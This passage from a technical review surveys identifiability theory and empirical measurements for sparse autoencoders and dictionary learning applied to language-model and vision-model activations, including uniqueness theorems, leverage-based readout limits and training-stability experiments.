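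|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, main theorem | Zero on average | 1 | 7 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Arora and colleagues, weaker assumptions | Any signs | 3 | 8 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, clustering | +1 or −1 | 3 | 5 | 10⁶ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating | Independent and bounded | 2 | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Gribonval and colleagues, local minimum | Bounded, loosely uncorrelated | 2 or 3 | 16 | 10¹⁸ |

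The random packing satisfies the spark condition for up to 2,048 active features, so enough data would identify it. But the guarantees for practical learning cover only about three active features, far below the 50 or 100 that the autoencoders in Qwen-Scope use. These limits come from the methods of proof. Arora and colleagues mention a later algorithm that finds an approximate dictionary with k almost proportional to d, though its running time grows faster than any polynomial. They left extending their own results to matrices with the restricted isometry property as a major open problem.

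### Two opposite features or one signed feature

An antipodal pair violates the spark condition, and its coherence of 1 is four times the maximum that Gribonval and colleagues allow. It also violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition, even when its two members never occur together, because that condition applies to the combined directions of any two sets of active features.

Suppose "hot" has the direction w and "cold" has −w, with non-negative strengths a and b. Then the activation vector is h = (a − b)w, which a single "temperature" feature with a signed strength could also produce. We can't tell from activation vectors which description is correct. We get two features if we require non-negative strengths and one if we allow negative strengths.

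Merging the pairs makes the learning problem much easier. A dictionary of d antipodal pairs in d dimensions becomes an orthonormal basis of d signed features, with a coherence of zero. Cohen and Gillis proved that when the n directions are independent and there is no noise, on the order of n³/(n − k)² well-spread samples are enough to identify them. For 4,096 signed features with 50 active, that is about 4,200 samples if we set the constant to one. We can then split each signed feature into its positive and negative parts, which recovers the original pairs as long as the two members of a pair are never active together.

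When features are active together, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activation vector perfectly and still get their strengths wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and whose strengths are 0.5, 1 and 0.8. Together they produce the activation vector (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder that has learned all three directions returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the vector exactly but understate the second feature and miss the third.

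Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible in the limit where almost every input has only one active feature, if no two directions overlap positively. They also claim that the best autoencoder with n columns is then unique. Their training loss contains only the reconstruction error, however, and for a ReLU autoencoder the claim fails for antipodal pairs. For any unit vector u,

ReLU(⟨u, h⟩)·u + ReLU(−⟨u, h⟩)·(−u) = ⟨u, h⟩·u.

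Adding these terms over any orthonormal basis gives h. An autoencoder whose columns are the vectors of that basis and their opposites therefore reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, whatever the true directions are. For example, with two antipodal pairs in a plane, rotating the learned dictionary by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction error at zero. The mistake is visible only in the codes, which now use two active features where one would be enough.

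### Features that always occur together

Perpendicular directions can also be impossible to learn. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always active together, with independent, non-negative strengths. Their contributions fill a quarter of the plane. The directions (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1), scaled to unit length, generate a wider sector that contains this quarter. Every contribution is therefore a non-negative combination of these two directions as well, and using them makes no code less sparse. Infinitely many other pairs fit the data equally well. If the two strengths instead keep a fixed ratio, the contributions all lie along a single direction.

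The singleton intersection property rules out two features that always occur together, because every active set that contains one also contains the other. Arora and colleagues exclude this case by assuming in their main theorem that features occur together at most a constant factor more often than they would by chance. If 50 of 65,536 equally common features are active at a time, two that always occur together do so about 1,300 times as often as they would by chance.

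A milder version of the problem arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "cat" is active only when "animal" is, and that their strengths are x_c and x_a. Peng and colleagues use the identity

x_a w_a + x_c w_c = (x_a + λx_c)·w_a + x_c·(w_c − λw_a),

where λ can be any non-negative number. The new codes are non-negative, and each feature is active on exactly the same inputs as before. The data therefore show when "cat" is active, but not its exact direction. If w_c and w_a overlap positively, setting λ equal to their overlap makes the new directions perpendicular. A learned dictionary with perpendicular parent and child directions is thus no evidence that the network's own directions are perpendicular.

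### A uniqueness theorem with a factor of two

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of columns and the same limit on active features. Peng and colleagues asked whether a dictionary of another size could describe a language model's activations equally well. They assume the linear model holds exactly, with at most k active features, and call these features atomic.

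The directions must satisfy a one-sided form of restricted isometry: for some fixed γ above zero,

‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. This allows a good deal of overlap. For two unit vectors, it requires only an overlap of at most 1 − γ² in absolute value, which is 0.75 for γ = 0.5. But it excludes antipodal pairs for every γ, so the theory doesn't cover the arrangement that the small ReLU networks often chose.

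Peng and colleagues also require rich data. For every set of k features, there must be texts that activate only features in this set, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now suppose a rival dictionary with m columns satisfies the same isometry condition for its own codes and describes every activation vector exactly, with at most k′ active features. Then:

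- k′ is at least k.
- If m = n and k′ = k, the rival is the same dictionary with its features renumbered.
- If m is less than n, k′ is at least 2k.

Leaving out even one of a million features therefore doubles the number of active features that some text needs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space, but describing a tree alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

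The proof first uses richness to show that any k true directions lie in the span of at most k′ columns of the rival. It then links each true direction to the rival columns that appear in its sparse code. Because the true directions are independent, any set of up to 2k of them is linked to at least as many columns as there are directions in the set. If k′ is below 2k, any k true directions are linked to at most 2k − 1 columns in total. Peng and colleagues proved that, given these two facts, every true direction can be assigned its own rival column, so the rival has at least n columns. They used AI to prove the theorem in its final form and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

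For much smaller dictionaries, another of their theorems is stronger. For almost every choice of the true directions, a rival with more than d columns needs

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(n − m)/n.

In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary 10% too small would need at least 411 active features on some text.

Richness is a very strong assumption. With 131,072 features, 128 of them active at a time, more than 10⁴³⁹ sets of features would have to occur, each with infinitely many combinations of strengths. Many of these sets make no sense, such as those that combine "the whole text is in French" with "the whole text is in Chinese". Garfinkle and Hillar require far fewer active sets, but they don't consider rivals that use more active features.

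### The recovery principle

A real autoencoder probably has fewer columns than the model has features, and it never reconstructs the activation vectors exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a result for dictionaries that are too small. Let p_i be the share of texts on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most frequent. An autoencoder with m columns recovers the direction and the activity of every feature with

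p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or n. They call this the recovery principle. It assumes that the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, that the autoencoder uses the correct k, and that exactly k features are active on every text. No feature may depend too closely on another, and the strengths must be spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of features the principle guarantees grows like m^(1−1/α). For α = 2 and m = 4,096, that would be 64 features if the constants were one. But the constant C in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for k = 32, so the principle guarantees nothing at real sizes unless the autoencoder has room for practically every feature. In the simulations by Peng and colleagues, autoencoders recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The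 principle is more useful for making predictions than for guaranteeing recovery.

It predicts that small autoencoders learn frequent features, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. It also predicts that autoencoders trained on different texts share the features that are common in both sets of texts. A version for hierarchies covers parent features such as "animal" and child features such as "cat", and predicts that large enough autoencoders detect both.

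### Tests on autoencoders of nine sizes

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 with 3,072 dimensions and llama-embed-nemotron-8b with 4,096. They trained autoencoders on about 90 million vectors from each, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 columns, with 32 to 128 active features. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each feature could have only one partner in the other autoencoder.

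In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a matching direction in all five larger autoencoders. Comparing the features' activity on texts instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Allowing the small autoencoder 128 active features instead of 32 lowered the figures for directions to 58.7% and 63.6%.

Chance can't explain these matches, since a cosine of 0.7 is almost 39 standard deviations above the mean for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. But the threshold also accepts mixtures of features. The direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Peng and colleagues argue that small autoencoders learn such mixtures, which they call molecules. One feature in the 4,096-column Gemini autoencoder responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers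 and the Transformers films, while the largest autoencoder had separate features for them. Some of the 70% may therefore be mixtures rather than atomic features.

The link between a feature's persistence and its frequency is more specific evidence for the recovery principle. In 80% to 92% of comparisons in autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 columns, a feature that persisted at all larger sizes was more frequent than one that didn't. However, any learning method should learn frequent features more reliably because it has more examples of them.

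Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Similarity between the collections therefore can't fully explain the autoencoders' higher overlap, though a bias they all share still could.

Peng and colleagues studied hierarchies using the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. Average detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 columns. As predicted, the feature for words that start with "a" lost many of the words starting with "ab" as columns were added, then regained them. It detected 96% of them in the smallest autoencoder, 24% with 2,048 columns and 95% with 131,072. The loss disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders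 more active features, so the cause may have been too low a k rather than too few columns. The directions for different prefixes also became closer to perpendicular, with the median cosine falling from 0.14 at 32,768 columns to 0.01 at 131,072.

All three predictions held, but these experiments don't test the premises of the uniqueness theorem. Nobody knows the true n, k or directions for either model. Shi and colleagues point out that a theorem of this kind applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold or if another result covers cases where they don't. Finding a learned feature with a recognizable meaning doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

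In the largest Gemini autoencoder, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of features that behaved like a parent and a child, such as "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". If the model's own features behave this way, a child never occurs without its parent, so the data aren't rich and one of the premises fails. The version of the recovery principle for hierarchies still applies to when such features are active, but not to their directions.

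## What dictionaries learned from real models look like

Researchers don't know a language model's true feature directions, so they can only measure the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. These dictionaries may combine several features in one column and miss rare features. Overlap between columns is evidence about the model only if the training method didn't cause it.

### Leverage and the readout floor

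Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, asked how much interference remains when each feature has the best possible linear probe. Suppose a probe g reads feature i at the right scale, so that ⟨g, w_i⟩ = 1. With F = WWᵀ, its squared overlaps with all the other directions add up to gᵀFg − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = ⟨g, w_i⟩² ≤ (gᵀFg)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i).

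The last factor is the feature's leverage, h_i = w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i. The other directions therefore contribute at least 1/h_i − 1, and the probe F⁻¹w_i/h_i achieves this minimum. The feature can be read without interference when its leverage is 1. Low leverage means that it is easy to imitate by combining other features.

Leverage has already appeared as the upper limit on a feature's dimensionality in the proof by Ivanov and colleagues, where the limits added up to d. Because the total is fixed, the sum of the 1/h_i is smallest when every feature has a leverage of d/n. The mean squared overlap between a probe and another feature's direction is then (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. This is the readout floor. Dividing the mean squared overlap of the best probes by the floor gives the ratio

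R = (d/(n(n − d)))·(Σ 1/h_i − n),

which is 1 when leverage is perfectly even and larger otherwise.

In the colour triangle, each direction has a leverage of 2/3 and R is 1. If red instead points along one axis of the plane while green and blue both point along the other, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and R is 4/3. No decoder can then tell green from blue, yet the average interference is only a third above the floor. R is 1 for every unit-length tight frame, including an orthonormal basis listed twice and a dictionary of antipodal pairs. So R measures how evenly the features are spread across the space, and it can fail to detect even the largest overlaps.

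Random directions come close to the floor without training. When n is much larger than d, they cover all dimensions almost equally, so each direction has a leverage close to d/n. Closeness to the floor is therefore a sign that training finds efficient arrangements only if a random dictionary of the same shape does worse. Borobia and colleagues point out that other work has treated closeness itself as such a sign.

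### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 40 released matrices. Only 24 are sparse autoencoders, according to the abstract and the full table of results, although they call all 40 sparse autoencoders in the introduction. Eleven of the 24 belong to Qwen-Scope, and the rest belong to two small language models, three to Pythia-160m and ten to SmolLM2-135M. The other 16 are weight matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a model that mixes convolution and attention layers. Their columns are the directions in which the model's neurons write their outputs, so nobody fitted them to activation vectors as a dictionary of features.

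After scaling every column to length one, Borobia and colleagues compared each matrix with a random one of the same shape. The random matrices had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released matrices had higher ratios than their random counterparts, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The lowest and highest of these ratios both come from Qwen-Scope, so the range is the same for the 24 autoencoders alone.

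| Autoencoders trained on | Number | d | n | R | R for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 11 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 or 65,536 | 1.0055–1.2018 | 1.0000–1.0001 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 768 | 4,084 to 65,536 | 1.0674–1.0749 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0105–1.1351 | 1.0001 |
| SmolLM2-135M with random weights | 10 | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0038–1.0065 | 1.0001 |

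These differences are consistent but small. A ratio of 1.20 means the root-mean-square overlap with the best probes is about 10% above the floor. The layer mattered more than the number of columns. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, R was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. Increasing the number of columns sixteenfold for Pythia changed R by less than 0.01.

The ratio R is a poor measure of how close the learned directions are to orthogonal. The best probes compensate for any stretching of the activation space, so stretching leaves R unchanged even when it makes directions nearly parallel. The dictionary built earlier by adding the same large vector to every direction has cosine similarities of about 0.9, but its R can still be close to 1. R also depends on columns that the autoencoder never activates, because they affect the leverage of all the others. Two autoencoders that compute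 the same function can therefore have different ratios.

### Where one-step reading must fail

Low leverage also limits what a one-step reader can do in the worst case. Suppose w_i is a combination of other directions, w_i = Σ z_j w_j, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. After we move the negative terms to the left, the left side is an average of activation vectors in which feature i is on, and the right side is an average of activation vectors in which it is off. The two averages are equal, and the linear reading of an average is the average of the readings, so no threshold can have all the readings from the first group above it and all those from the second below.

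The number of active features needed for such a collision depends on the size of the coefficients. In the shortest combination that imitates w_i, the squared coefficients add up to h_i/(1 − h_i). Their absolute values therefore add up to at most √((n − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)). For leverages up to 1/2, every one-step reader of on/off features must fail on some set of at most s features once

s ≥ 1 + √((n − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)).

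With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions and perfectly even leverage, this result proves failure at 68 or more active features. Random directions have slightly uneven leverage, which lowers the threshold to about 67. For the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions, the earlier test guaranteed success with seven active features, so neither result settles the cases in between.

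In the 40 released matrices, failure is provable once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. That is 4 to 40 fewer features than in random matrices of the same shape. The 24 autoencoders use 50 or 64 features on each input, so each has at least one feature that no one-step reader can detect correctly on every set of that size. The same proof covers random directions of these shapes, except at 4,096 dimensions.

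This result applies to the worst set of features for the worst feature, and such a set may never occur in text. The bound can also be far from the true limit. In one small network, it guaranteed failure only at 11 active features, although one-step reading already failed at about four. Borobia and colleagues also note that the early failures aren't independent evidence for the higher ratios, because both come from the same leverages.

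### Autoencoders for an untrained model

Training an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage on any data, in which case the ratios would not be evidence about language models. The research group EleutherAI released autoencoders that can be used to check this. Ten of them were trained on activations from different layers of SmolLM2-135M, and ten on activations from the same layers of a copy with random weights, using the same training recipe and text.

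The autoencoders for the random copy had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model at every layer. These are still slightly above the ratio for random directions, 1.0001, though Borobia and colleagues describe them as a return to the floor. At layer 18, the random copy's excess over random directions is about 5% of the trained model's. At layer 3, where the trained model's ratio is only 1.0105, it is over 40%.

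So the fitting method explains little of the unevenness where it is large. The rest depends on what the model learned, but may not necessarily reflect how the model's features are arranged, because training also changes how much activation vectors vary in different directions, and an autoencoder may place its columns accordingly. The comparison covers a single small model.

### Small networks with two different losses

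Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to see how the loss affected the directions. Each network had d neurons and had to output ReLU(x_i) for each of its n inputs, nearly all of which were zero at any time. One group minimized the average squared error (L²) and another the average fourth power of the error (L⁴).

For each feature, a linear program gave the exact limit on one-step reading with the best probe. A limit of 8.9, for example, means that reading works for every set of up to eight active features and fails for some set of nine. The table gives the ratio R followed by the limit for the worst feature, for networks with n = 2d:

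| d | Random directions | Trained with L⁴ | Trained with L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0187; 3.2 | 1.0006; 4.5 | 18.6; 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0099; 4.4 | 1.0003; 6.0 | 25.0; 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.0049; 6.2 | 1.0002; 8.0 | 29.9; 1.0 |
| 400 | 1.0025; 8.9 | 1.0001; 10.5 | 32.3; 1.1 |

The L² networks gave some features nearly a whole dimension and others almost none. In one group with 50 neurons, leverage ranged from 0.009 to 0.994. The ReLU changed very little in these networks, setting only about 5% of the neurons' inputs to zero. The L² networks resemble the networks without a ReLU in the toy-model work, which kept the most important features and dropped the rest. A fourth-power loss penalizes dropping a feature more heavily, because one large error adds much more to the loss than several small ones.

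The large ratios for L² are partly due to unequal lengths of the feature directions. Borobia and colleagues rescaled the columns of the released matrices to remove such differences, so their 1.20 isn't comparable with the 32 here.

Training with L⁴ improved the directions. When the researchers froze random directions and trained only the output weights, the limit at d = 100 was 4.1, compared with 6.0 when they trained both. But the advantage over random directions shrank from 42% at d = 50 to 18% at d = 400. All the networks at a given width had the same number of training steps, so the larger ones may have needed more. The ratio R would not have shown most of this improvement, since its value for random directions is already within 2% of the floor.

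### Isometry on the combinations that occur

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies whether two training runs give the same dictionary and the same active features. It cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and its approximate opposite. Each such pair splits a property that can vary both ways, like "hot" and "cold" in the earlier example. Dictionaries that contain these opposites fail every test that requires low overlap between all pairs of columns.

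Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes to the same input. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), with the last two scaled to length one. The point (1, 1) is an equal mixture of the first two and also of the last two. If two features can be active at once, two encoders can reconstruct every point in the plane equally well while using different features.

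Nelson and colleagues extend this example to any k of at least 2 in what they call an impossibility theorem. They prove that dictionaries with this defect exist, but not that trained autoencoders have it. In their construction, all the directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, so the dictionary fails the spark condition badly. One of the two encoders must also output negative strengths for some inputs, which a ReLU can't do.

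Their positive result uses the approximate restricted isometry property, a weaker form of the restricted isometry property that applies only to pairs of inputs that the data can produce. For each pair, let S be the set of features active in at least one of the two inputs. The usual inequality, with constant δ, must hold for every vector that is non-zero only on S. Two feature directions can therefore overlap heavily if no such S contains both features.

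Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders with this property have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both reconstruct almost every input to within a small error and the data are varied enough. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When they later checked the proof in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra, they found that one of their assumptions was too weak. The corrected theorem requires the strengths on each active set to fill some region of k-dimensional space.

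It also requires that, for every feature, two inputs can have only that feature in common. Child features such as "cat" fail this requirement because they never occur without their parent feature, and Peng and colleagues found many of them.

### What the isometry measurements show

Calculating δ for every pair of inputs would take too much computation. Nelson and colleagues instead took the 2k features with the largest readings on one input, which they expected to include the most troublesome combinations. They then averaged the squared differences between 1 and the eigenvalues of those features' Gram matrix. For unit-length directions, this equals the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others in the set, averaged over the set.

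The measurements used autoencoders with 4,096 columns and 40 active features on 768-dimensional activation vectors. Random directions would score about 79/768, or 0.103. The standard autoencoder, which keeps the 40 largest readings, scored 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on the vision model DINOv2. The Pythia score corresponds to a root-mean-square overlap of 0.048 within the sets, compared with 0.036 for random directions. Features with large readings on the same input overlap somewhat more than random ones, but most are still far from parallel.

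This is some evidence for the weaker condition but doesn't establish it, because the property depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1, which an average can hide. Three exactly opposite pairs among 80 otherwise random directions would produce a score of about 0.18, the same as Pythia's, although such a set violates the property for every δ below 1. Even without opposite pairs, a score of 0.183 implies that δ is at least √0.183, or 0.43, for some sets. That is above 0.41, the limit below which recovery by basis pursuit is guaranteed. Random directions also exceed this limit, since 80 of them in 768 dimensions typically have a δ of about 0.75.

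### How much two training runs agree

To improve stability, Nelson and colleagues changed the standard autoencoder in three stages. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one column could represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty on the isometry score, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. For each version, they trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds and paired the columns of the resulting dictionaries.

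The table gives the results for Pythia. Agreement on active features is the number of features active in both autoencoders divided by the number active in either. The last column gives this agreement when orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the features from the learned dictionaries instead.

| Version | Squared reconstruction error | Isometry score | Cosine similarity of paired columns | Agreement on active features | Agreement with matching pursuit |
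|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Two standard autoencoders learned directions more similar than those of random dictionaries, which would have a similarity below 0.15. Yet they agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical input. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31 without changing the isometry score. Adding the penalty then lowered the score, but it also lowered the agreement to about 28. The penalty did help matching pursuit, which suggests that the dictionary had become easier to decode but the one-step encoder couldn't benefit from the change. On DINOv2, the penalty improved agreement under both methods, from 0.52 to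 0.59 for the encoder and from 0.37 to 0.39 for matching pursuit.

Synthetic data show more clearly that a good isometry score doesn't ensure stability. With 4,096 random true directions in 768 dimensions, all four versions scored between 0.098 and 0.106, as expected for random directions. But their agreement on active features ranged from 0.11 for the standard version to 0.997 for the version with the five-step encoder, while the squared reconstruction error fell from 0.447 to 0.001. This fits the theorem, which requires accurate reconstruction as well as isometry.

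The standard version had a disadvantage in this test because half of the true strengths were negative. It would have needed 8,192 columns to represent both signs of every feature, but it had only 4,096. In a second test, the true directions formed clusters. The version with the five-step encoder was again the most stable, with an agreement of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for the version with only the penalty. However, its isometry score was 0.230, more than twice that of the penalty-only version.

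The theorem's condition of accurate reconstruction doesn't hold for real activation vectors. Even the most accurate Pythia autoencoder left about 15% of the squared length of the unit-length vectors unexplained, and it was also the least stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but they think the autoencoders may also be too small.

### Coherent dictionaries with separated active features

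The contrast between the whole dictionary and the features active together is sharper in autoencoders with a matching-pursuit encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 columns and 10 active features. They calculated the Babel function for the full dictionary and for the features active on the same image. The matching-pursuit autoencoder had a more coherent dictionary than any of four standard designs, but less overlap among its active features.

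A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), found the same pattern in activation vectors from four large vision models, using dictionaries with 25 columns per dimension. The standard autoencoders learned less coherent dictionaries than the matching-pursuit version, but the features they activated together overlapped more.

The standard dictionaries may not be nearly orthogonal, even though they have lower Babel scores than the matching-pursuit ones. A single pair of opposite columns brings the Babel function close to 1 when it is computed over just one other feature.

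Matching pursuit tends to choose separated directions because, after it chooses a direction w, the remainder r is perpendicular to w. If another direction has an overlap of c with w, its inner product with r is at most √(1 − c²)·‖r‖. For an overlap of 0.9, this bound is 44% of the remainder's length. A near-copy of a direction already chosen is therefore rarely chosen next, even when the model's features overlap.

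### Is the geometry in the model or in the method?

The low overlap among features chosen by matching pursuit is thus weak evidence about the vision models, because the pattern reversed when the encoder changed, even though the activation vectors were the same. The encoder also affected which features the autoencoders found. With CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, standard autoencoders mostly learned features that respond only to images or only to captions, while the matching-pursuit version learned many that respond to both.

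Tests with known directions can show whether an encoder's biases lead to the correct features, but the result depends on the data. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used 20 true features arranged in a hierarchy, with parent directions perpendicular to those of their children. Matching pursuit recovered this structure when related features overlapped little or moderately, while the standard designs tested, including one made for hierarchies, distorted it in different ways. However, matching pursuit is biased towards perpendicular levels. It matched the true features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which wasn't built around that arrangement.

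The isometry score of 0.114 on Pythia came from an autoencoder that was penalized for high scores during training, so it can't be evidence that the model's features have this property. The standard autoencoder's score of 0.183 is better evidence because its training did not target the score directly. Synthetic tests also show that the measure gives the expected value when the true directions are random. The isometry scores still lack the comparison that Borobia and colleagues made for leverage, in which the same autoencoder is trained on a model with random weights.

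Even a well-conditioned and stable dictionary may not contain the most useful features for changing a model's behaviour. Nelson and colleagues tested their Pythia autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. All four versions detected known concepts with similar accuracy (0.906 to 0.909). Another test removes a misleading correlation from a classifier by setting selected features to zero. The isometry penalty raised the score from 0.330 to 0.348, but the standard autoencoder scored 0.381 despite its less stable features. This test may favour the standard autoencoder because its feature strengths can't be negative, so zero clearly means that a feature is absent. In a third test, which measures whether removing a feature affects only the intended concept, the standard version and the one with the penalty both scored 0.043.
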